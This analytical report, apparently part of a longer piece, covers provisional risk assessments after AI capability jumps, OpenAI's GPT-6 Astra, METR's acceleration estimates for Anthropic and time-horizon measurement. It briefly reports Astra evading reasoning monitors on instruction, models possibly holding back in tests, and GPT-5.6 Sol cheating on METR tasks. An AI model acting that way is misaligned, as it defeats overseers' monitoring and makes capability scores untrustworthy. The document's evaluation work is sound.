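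The developer then sets an upper bound, the highest level of capability that the tests so far have not ruled out. A few days of failed attempts rule out very little. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. After 20 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and an attacker who made 50 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. After 300 failures, it could still be as high as 1%, which would give the same attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

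The bound also has to allow for weak elicitation. METR thought it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with a very expensive harness, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, though it judged this would still be far below the level needed for sabotage. A model might also hold back during tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation that overcomes this problem or for a "conservative upper bound" on the results. Errors that inflate a score are less urgent. If a model has seen the answers to a test, the bound will be too high, which leads to some unnecessary caution until testers have checked whether the jump is real.

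If the bound includes a dangerous level, the developer acts as if the system had reached it. OpenAI did this before Astra, planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level for cybersecurity, one step below Critical. The company applies a similar rule to individual alerts from its monitoring system. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

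The assessment then has to state which model version, harness and users it covers. A finding based on 40 employees using one version inside an isolated network is weak evidence of the risk when customers connect the same version to their own tools.

Anthropic's pilot report also extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. METR agreed that the risk would be low for models inside that scope and that Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them. A clause like this saves a developer from repeating the argument for every small revision, but somebody has to decide which models it covers. METR based its view of Opus 4.1 partly on information that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR considered the removal justified, and Anthropic followed METR's suggestion to publish some details of how the two models differed. Outside readers still could not fully check whether Opus 4.1 was in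 scope.

By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Time horizons can't be compared directly with minutes of independent action, but an argument that relies on a model being unreliable beyond tens of minutes could hardly cover Opus 4.6 without new evidence. To guard against a step change, a scope clause should state its limit as a test result and exclude any model that nobody has measured.

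The assessment also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner. A sensible date is a few days after testers expect their fuller results. The events should include the developer's usual triggers, a test result above the bound, the failure of a safeguard the assessment relies on, and any change to the version, tools or users it covers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can re-evaluate existing assessments if new data surface.

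Finally, the assessment specifies who may renew it. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such decisions, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Leaders working toward a release date will be tempted to keep renewing a permission. Requiring new evidence for every renewal, and referring a second renewal to the board committee, would make that harder.

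Here is how the entries might look for an imaginary model that has just done unexpectedly well on cybersecurity tests:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Covers | The version of 3 March, in the company's standard coding harness, used by 40 named employees |
| Does not cover | Later versions, other harnesses, customers |
| Old claims withdrawn | The model cannot complete a network attack unaided; monitoring catches most rule-breaking |
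| Upper bound | No complete attack in 20 attempts, so a success rate of up to 14% |
| Treated as | Above the dangerous level for cyberattacks |
| Restrictions | No internet access; a monitor on every run; no use on security systems |
| Valid until | 31 March |
| Ends early if | The version, tools or users change; the model gains unauthorised access; a test attack succeeds; the monitor fails |
| Renewal | Head of safety, once, with new test results; after that, the board committee |
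| On expiry | Use stops and the restrictions stay |

None of these entries requires a finished estimate of the harm. Assessors can re-estimate each link in the chain from capability to damage later, when they have results to use.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest public example of a developer acting on an upper bound. The company described it in a series of posts, mainly *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

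| Date | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; monitored all uses of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Kept many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements for that run were in place | Restarted the run |
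| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced limits on access to its advanced cyber functions |
| 3 September | Safeguards are sufficient for release | Began the release |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and announced the restrictions the next day. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra could have spent nearly four more weeks under controls meant for weaker models.

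The later tests, which OpenAI ran and reported itself, supported the early caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

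OpenAI treated Astra as if it had reached the Critical level, but did not stop all work on it. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. In August OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new rules, although it was still defining and introducing some of them. One defense is that Astra was not yet confirmed as Critical and that testing it required running it. A strict reading of "act as if it were reached" would have required a full halt until the standards were ready.

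The 7 August announcement also lacked several parts of a provisional assessment. It gave no expiry date, named nobody who could extend or end the arrangement, and did not list the earlier safety claims OpenAI had withdrawn. The company did publish updates, but it had not committed to a date for them.

OpenAI was relying partly on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, a restriction that proved weaker than it might have seemed in August. On 3 September, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and the evasions occurred mainly in tests designed to provoke them. But a finding like this should end a provisional assessment early, because it affects the controls that made continued use acceptable.

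OpenAI released the model gradually. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records that OpenAI initially restricted access to selected organisations. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but was blocked from building attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more access later. Limiting both who can use a model and what it can do lets a developer release it without assuming that every safeguard will work for everyone.

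The assessment kept changing after release. The change log in OpenAI's system card (2026) lists updated alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, a new appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents are a new way of using the model, so a scope clause written for the original release should not automatically cover them.

### Cost and habitual alarm

Acting on a bound takes money and time. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost weeks to a competitor unnecessarily.

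Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on numbers that nobody knows well. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a disaster would cause $200 billion in damage, and there is an even chance that the model has the dangerous capability. If a month's hold would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point when the capability is real, the hold is worth $1 billion. If it would cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it is worth $10 million, and a full halt at a large developer could easily cost more than that.

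A sceptic can therefore accept the whole procedure and still reject a full halt. Sceptics and supporters of a halt disagree about how likely a disaster is during a few weeks of restricted use, and the available tests seldom settle the question. Restrictions that cause little disruption, such as cutting internet access or limiting the number of users, are worth imposing on almost any estimate of that risk. More disruptive restrictions need a stronger case, and the developer can add them if the early results get worse.

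Habitual alarm is harder to answer, because "cannot rule out" will be true of more and more models as they improve. Stating a probability helps. The generic California values give a 10% chance that a large earthquake will be followed within a week by one at least as large. Nine times in ten this doesn't happen, but that doesn't make the forecast a false alarm. Similarly, a developer that gives each of many models a 30% chance of being dangerous should expect most of them not to be, and can check whether about three in ten were.

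The Department of Energy allows a few days to confirm a concern because declaring a problem too hastily also does harm. It says that investigating a possible inadequacy should not count against a contractor, although failing to evaluate one properly might. When many concerns arise at once, it suggests that the contractor shut down, or agree with the department on a schedule for handling them in order of safety significance, unless there is an imminent hazard. AI developers could adopt all of these practices without new law.

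The expiry date also helps because someone must then lift the warning, confirm it or explain in writing why it has to continue. By OpenAI's own account, its early warning about Astra proved correct, but one case is too few to show how often such warnings will be right. If a developer keeps renewing warnings because its tests can never lower the bound, the tests are at fault, and the developer should improve them before it relaxes the rule.

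## Checking whether the jump is real

A provisional assessment gives testers time to find out whether a higher score reflects higher ability. The easiest check is to rerun the old model under the new model's conditions, with the same harness, time limits and grader. If the gap between the two models closes, the jump came from the change in test conditions. If the gap remains, analysts can compare the new score with the earlier trend and ask whether progress has jumped once or sped up.

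### A line with a break in it

The usual tool is a broken-line regression, which fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it:

score = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T) + error

Here t is time in years, T is the break date, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. a is the score at the start of the record, and b is the old rate of progress in points a year. c is the level shift, the number of points scores jump at the break. d is the slope change, so the new rate is b + d.

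Analysts often leave out c, which forces the two lines to meet at the break. This makes the chart easier to read, but it also makes a one-off jump look like faster progress. For example, models might gain 12 points a year, jump 6 points at the break and then continue to gain 12 points a year. Four new models released 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the break would each score 6 points above the old line. With the old line held fixed and c left out, the best-fitting d is 6 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.75² + 1²) = 8. The fitted rate is therefore 20 points a year, or 1.67 times the old one, although the true rate never changed.

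Putting c back helps only if enough models follow the break. A single model 6 points above the old line three months after the break fits a pure jump (c = 6, d = 0) and a pure change of pace (c = 0, d = 24) equally well. If the next model comes a year after the break, it should be 6 points above the old line if there was a jump, but 24 points above if the pace changed.

With only two later models, c and d fit the scores exactly, so any error in the scores carries over into the estimates. If scores are typically off by 2 points and the models are three months apart, the standard error of d is 2 × √2 ÷ 0.25, or about 11 points a year. The 95% interval then extends 22 points either way, too wide to tell a doubling from no change. Five models spread evenly over a year narrow it to about 5 points either way. It will therefore usually take several months after the jump to tell whether the pace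 has doubled.

### When the data suggest the date

These calculations hold only if the analyst knew the break date beforehand. In practice, people look at the chart, notice a high point and put the break just before it, which makes an ordinary fluctuation look significant. Any one score has about a 2.3% chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the line by luck, but among 20 models the chance that at least one does so is 37%.

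When the date of the suspected jump is fixed in advance, statisticians use the test in Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960), which compares the fit of one line with the fit of two. When the date is unknown, they use the Quandt–Andrews test, which calculates a statistic for every plausible date and compares the largest with a higher threshold. Andrews derived the thresholds in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993). In a simple case where only one coefficient may change, the threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a known date. Bai and Perron extended the approach to several breaks in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998).

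These standards assume long records, and AI indices are short. An analyst with 20 scores can instead generate thousands of artificial records from a single straight line with the same scatter as the real scores, search each for its best break, and count how often chance alone produces a break as strong as the observed one.

One method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a break only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. With 20 scores and two extra parameters (a date and a new slope), the break has to cut the squared error by at least 26%.

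The other safeguard is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of its four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models showed both a jump in scores and improvement two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the new rate precisely.

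The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on that setup. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

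### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic fitted its lines for Mythos Preview with two different break dates:

| Break placed at | Rate before (points a year) | Rate after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The old rate barely changes, but the new one more than doubles. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, and Opus 4.6 two months before. Both fitted lines rise by about 11 points over those periods, so the higher ratio comes mostly from fitting a similar gain into less than half the time. Over two months, an error of 2 points in one score would also change the slope by 12 points a year. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore close to useless as an estimate of lasting pace, and 1.86 is only somewhat better.

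Claude Opus 4.7 then landed close to the old line. A rough calculation of its effect starts from the fit with the break at Opus 4.5, holds the old line fixed, and treats Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 as the only later points. If Opus 4.7 is placed exactly on the old line, the ratio falls from 1.86 to about 1.4. An analyst who plots only record-setting models would leave Opus 4.7 out and see no fall, so analysts have to choose which models to include before they see the results. Epoch ran its analysis both on record-setters and on all main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

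The size of the jump also depends on how the analyst dates the models. Dating Mythos Preview by its first use inside Anthropic, six weeks before publication, puts it another 1.8 points above the old line. That is harmless if the analyst dates every model the same way, but it exaggerates the jump if the analyst still dates the older models by their release.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the jump: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training computation, general skills that make long tasks easier to learn, and AI tools that speed up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model, and a developer can't make its models five times larger every few months.

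### Anthropic's index against the public one

Outsiders also disputed whether Mythos Preview was above the trend. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to the scale of Epoch's public index, to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's. The gain looked less impressive on his chart. At least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, did not match Epoch's published figure, though most of the others did.

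Todd reported that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the public trend, while Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more programming tasks and more tasks that require independent action, while mathematics accounts for more of the movement at the top of Epoch's index. He had also heard that Anthropic's numbers were too high because it had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

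A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam's chart used Anthropic's own data, so it was not an independent measurement. A scaling error of this kind also cannot explain the acceleration. Multiplying every score by one constant and adding another changes both slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1.86. The conversion matters only when a chart includes both Anthropic's models and other companies' models.

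The two sides also used different baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, and Naam compared it with the best models from any company. A company that starts behind and catches up will be above its own trend while on the industry's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of the change to catching up. The company's own trend matters more for a risk assessment of Anthropic's models, because the previous assessment described those models, though the industry trend is the better guide for forecasting the whole field.

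### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the result on 5 November with much of its evidence redacted, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that, on the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

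METR's best estimate was that the pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only random error within one method. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration, so the choice of method adds real doubt beyond the noise in the scores. Taking this into account, METR thought the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

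Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison than they are. Only the first explanation is a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

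The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Thezvi argues that these models rule out an isolated jump at Mythos Preview.

The remaining possibility is a jump and a faster pace together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with other lines. A jump at Mythos Preview plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well, and starting the faster slope ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. These fits are informal, but they show that a jump can account for part of the speed-up in METR's headline figure. On METR's chart the new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about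 15. With a ratio of 1.63, the new rate would be about 25 points a year instead.

dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and inferred that each pair may be versions of the same underlying model. If so, they are not independent evidence, and a calculation that counts each as a separate model will give too narrow an interval.

The older Opus series seemed to return to its old pace in April but did not stay there. In dprkay's fit, the recent Opus models gain about 35 points a year, which is faster than the Mythos line, and Opus 5.5 almost reaches that line. This could be a temporary catch-up if Anthropic uses Mythos models to help train the smaller ones. Either way, treating Mythos Preview as an outlier was reasonable on the public evidence in April but looks wrong now.

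### Computation, training methods or AI assistance

The cause of an acceleration affects how long it is likely to last. METR found that faster growth in training computation was not responsible for the acceleration, but computation could still have contributed to progress. If a company's computation has tripled every year all along, it drives progress but can't explain why progress sped up. One unusually large model can also cause a jump without changing the long-run growth of computation, which is how dprkay reconciles METR's finding with the size of the Mythos Preview gain.

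METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would contribute 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. METR called the attribution substantially uncertain and thought that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

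The argument for AI assistance starts with each researcher's increased output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried, but others at METR disagree.

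Researchers also need computation for their experiments, so doubling their output does not double progress. A simple way to express this is:

change in pace = (change in researchers' output)^e

where e is below 1. Todd estimates that 1.6 times the output gives about 1.2 times the pace, which implies e = 0.39. On that figure, Anthropic would need six times the output to double its pace. Anthropic's own April estimate was far more demanding: it would need about ten times the fourfold gain that its staff then reported, or 40-fold, which implies e = 0.19. Kwa's minimum of a doubling in output would raise the pace by only 31% on the first figure and 14% on the second. It supports METR's direction but not, by itself, the size of METR's estimate. Staff surveys suggest larger gains, though METR found them hard to interpret.

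The speedup could also have happened without AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company has had one such speedup, and Anthropic's also appears in the public index. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method a year later. Epoch's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others makes this plausible.

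Future models can help distinguish between the explanations. If better training methods gave Anthropic a one-time increase in its rate of progress, that rate should stay near its present level or fall. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should rise further as the assistants improve, and companies that adopted reasoning training early should speed up a second time. So far nostalgebraist sees no second speed-up at the industry's frontier, but that observation relies on public scores, which leave out unreleased models.

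Hiring and spending may also have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes put hiring first or among the two biggest factors. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result is compatible with METR's, because training computation is only one input.

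METR says its estimate may be too high if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if the gains are confined to tasks that a computer can grade. It says the estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if automation is about to go further, or if the index understates practical effects, as it sometimes has before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR had no unrestricted access to the unreleased models and was analysing Anthropic's scores rather than producing its own. Even so, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his.

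### Cross-checks from other measures

A real acceleration should appear on tests that the developer did not choose, such as METR's time horizons, which are based on METR's own tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of these time horizons, finds growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is roughly twice as many doublings a year. The analysis forecasts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget.

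Cybersecurity is a useful check because Mythos Preview's gains there were so large. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, which makes the pace 1.7 times as fast. It also found that Mythos Preview had exceeded even the faster trend. But that trend began with the reasoning models of late 2024, which fits Epoch's account better than an explanation that starts with AI-assisted research in 2026.

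METR's newer tests of public models suggest the same. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Data from everyday work show less dramatic results. Naam uses records that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the models complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are more than 30 times higher. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks, so these results do not refute it, but they are a good reason not to apply a ratio of 1.9 to everything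 a model does.

### How a score can jump when skill does not

Some jumps come from the way a test is scored. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20. That is 12% when p is 90% and 54% when p is 97%. This improvement would raise the score from 90 to 97 on a test that gives partial credit, but would more than quadruple it on a test that gives credit only for a finished task.

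Both scores are valid. The step score is better for measuring how fast the underlying skill is improving, and the whole-task score is better for measuring how often a model completes an attack, which matters because a half-finished attack may do no harm. An assessor who traces a jump to the scoring has therefore explained it, but hasn't shown that the danger is unchanged.

Indices like Epoch's reduce the problem by estimating each question's difficulty and how sharply success on it rises with ability. Success on a 20-step task rises sharply, so a big gain on it moves the index less than the raw score suggests. This works only while the index contains enough questions near the new model's level. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are running short of such questions.

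Researchers argued about the same problem before these indices existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such abilities were common, dangerous ones could appear without warning.

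Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, performance rose smoothly with model size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made jumps appear in image models by choosing a similarly harsh score.

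Later work found that some jumps remain even with smoother scores. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), found that training small models further on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could use this to predict where it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Testers can therefore avoid some surprises by recording partial progress and looking for it in smaller models. But predicting up to four times ahead gives little warning when a developer can scale up by more than that in one step.

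### A short checklist

1. Run the old model again with the new model's harness, settings and grader.
2. Look for leaked answers, cheating and tests that the best models have outgrown.
3. Fix in advance which models count, and date them all in the same way.
4. Fit the trend with and without a level shift, and publish both results.
5. If the scores suggested the break date, use a test for an unknown date or a simulation.
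6. Repeat the analysis with another index, other developers' models and any unreleased models.
7. Compare success on whole tasks with success on single steps.
8. Write down which scores from the next few models would change the conclusion.

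## Measuring a system that has outgrown its tests

Once testers know that a jump is real, they have to find out how large it is. They can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from scores, success rates and people's opinions, each of which works only over a limited range. A model that scores 98% on a test could be slightly better than its predecessor or much better, because the test has little room left to show a gain. Developers choose tests to suit the models they expect to build, so a model much stronger than expected is likely to score near the top of most of them.

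A step change in capability rules out the quickest of the three kinds of assessment described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This kind, a relative assessment, compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. It can clear the new model only if that model is weaker, or about as strong and protected by the same safeguards. After a step change the new model is stronger, so neither condition holds. Testers then need a bottleneck assessment, which checks for the particular skills that experts think hold attackers back, or a threat simulation, in which people work through much of an attack with and without the model. Both usually need experts and take longer than automated tests, which delays the answer when the developer most needs it quickly.

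### How METR fits a time horizon

Second Thoughts describes METR's original tasks as ranging from 66 single-step jobs that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and reads off where the curve crosses 50%, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains. The curve can be written as:

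odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k is the steepness of the curve. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when t equals h, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 16 hours. The odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 at four hours and even at about 16, so k is 1 and each doubling of task length halves the odds. On this curve, the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

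A time horizon is one point on the curve relating a model's success rate to task length, and the point that matters depends on the danger being assessed. An attacker who can try many times may need only a 20% success rate, which the model has on 64-hour tasks. A company that wants to leave the model unsupervised may need 99%, which limits the model to tasks of about ten minutes.

### Too few long tasks

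Tasks much shorter than a model's horizon are of little help in estimating that horizon. If Mythos Preview's horizon were 64 hours instead of 16, its success rate would rise only from 94% to 98% on one-hour tasks, but from 50% to 80% on 16-hour tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the longest tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were at least 16 hours long.

A model with a 16-hour horizon would average 2.5 successes on five 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would average 4. But by chance, the weaker model would solve at least 4 about 19% of the time, and the stronger model would solve 3 or fewer about 26% of the time. With 50 such tasks, testers would rarely confuse the two.

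METR gave Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends much further above 16 hours than below it because successes on medium-length tasks can rule out a very short horizon, but ruling out a very long one requires failures on long tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's caution that measurements at this level are noisy.

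The same problem had already affected Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The low end of the interval was below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours, so the interval alone could not rule out zero gain.

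After METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This suggests the method is fairly stable for models within its range. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already "nearly saturated".

Cheating makes the estimate even less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures may understate what the model could do honestly, counting them as successes credits it with skill it hasn't demonstrated, and leaving them out may remove some of the few long tasks testers have.

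The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at recent rates. A forecaster can handle this spread by applying one scoring rule to every model. Someone writing a provisional assessment needs an upper bound, and should start from the highest figure and lower it only if better tests justify doing so. The cheating also matters for the assessment, because a model that looks for forbidden shortcuts in a test may look for them in real work.

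### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results for public models on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

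With the new tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with an earlier estimate of about four. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year instead of eightfold. The change is too small to prove that progress has sped up again, but it is evidence against a slowdown that the old suite's ceiling might have hidden.

The new suite will eventually become too easy as well. If its longest tasks are ten times as long as before, and the length of task the system can complete grows tenfold a year, that will happen in about a year. Replacing the suite takes a lot of work because people have to be timed on the tasks. If three people each attempt 20 tasks of 100 hours, they need 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of one person's full-time work.

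Testers can avoid much of this cost by estimating task lengths, but mistakes in the estimates can affect the trend. Doubling the estimated length of every task leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error in only the longest tasks changes it. For example, if the horizon appears to grow tenfold in a year, but the newest tasks are really half as long as estimated, the true growth is fivefold and the doubling time is about 5.2 months.

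Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty and collected human times. They also combine results into a single index, the MCI. Such an index can include tasks with no obvious length in hours, so it depends less on estimates of task length, but it still needs tasks that the newest models sometimes fail.

The models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply where a computer can check the answer, so it is harder to train models to choose a research direction, where the result may take months to become clear.

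A long time horizon is therefore more informative about some dangers than others. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in has succeeded, so hacking resembles the tasks on which models improve fastest. Automating AI research also requires judging which experiments are worth running, and the November results provide no evidence that models have improved as quickly at this.

Even for hacking, the tasks differ from real work in ways that Witkin lists and METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few punish a single mistake. A real intruder faces defenders who may respond to the first error. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If the bias is similar for short and long tasks, this objection weakens claims about how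 many hours of work a model can do more than it weakens claims about how quickly that number is growing.

### What the test conditions leave out

Even a test with plenty of hard tasks measures a model only under particular conditions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time.

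The standard harness gives the fairer comparison with other companies' models, so 62.7% is the score to use in a trend line. A risk assessor who wants to know what Astra can do when skilled people use it should start from 99.9%. An organisation that reports only one score will mislead either readers comparing models or those assessing risk.

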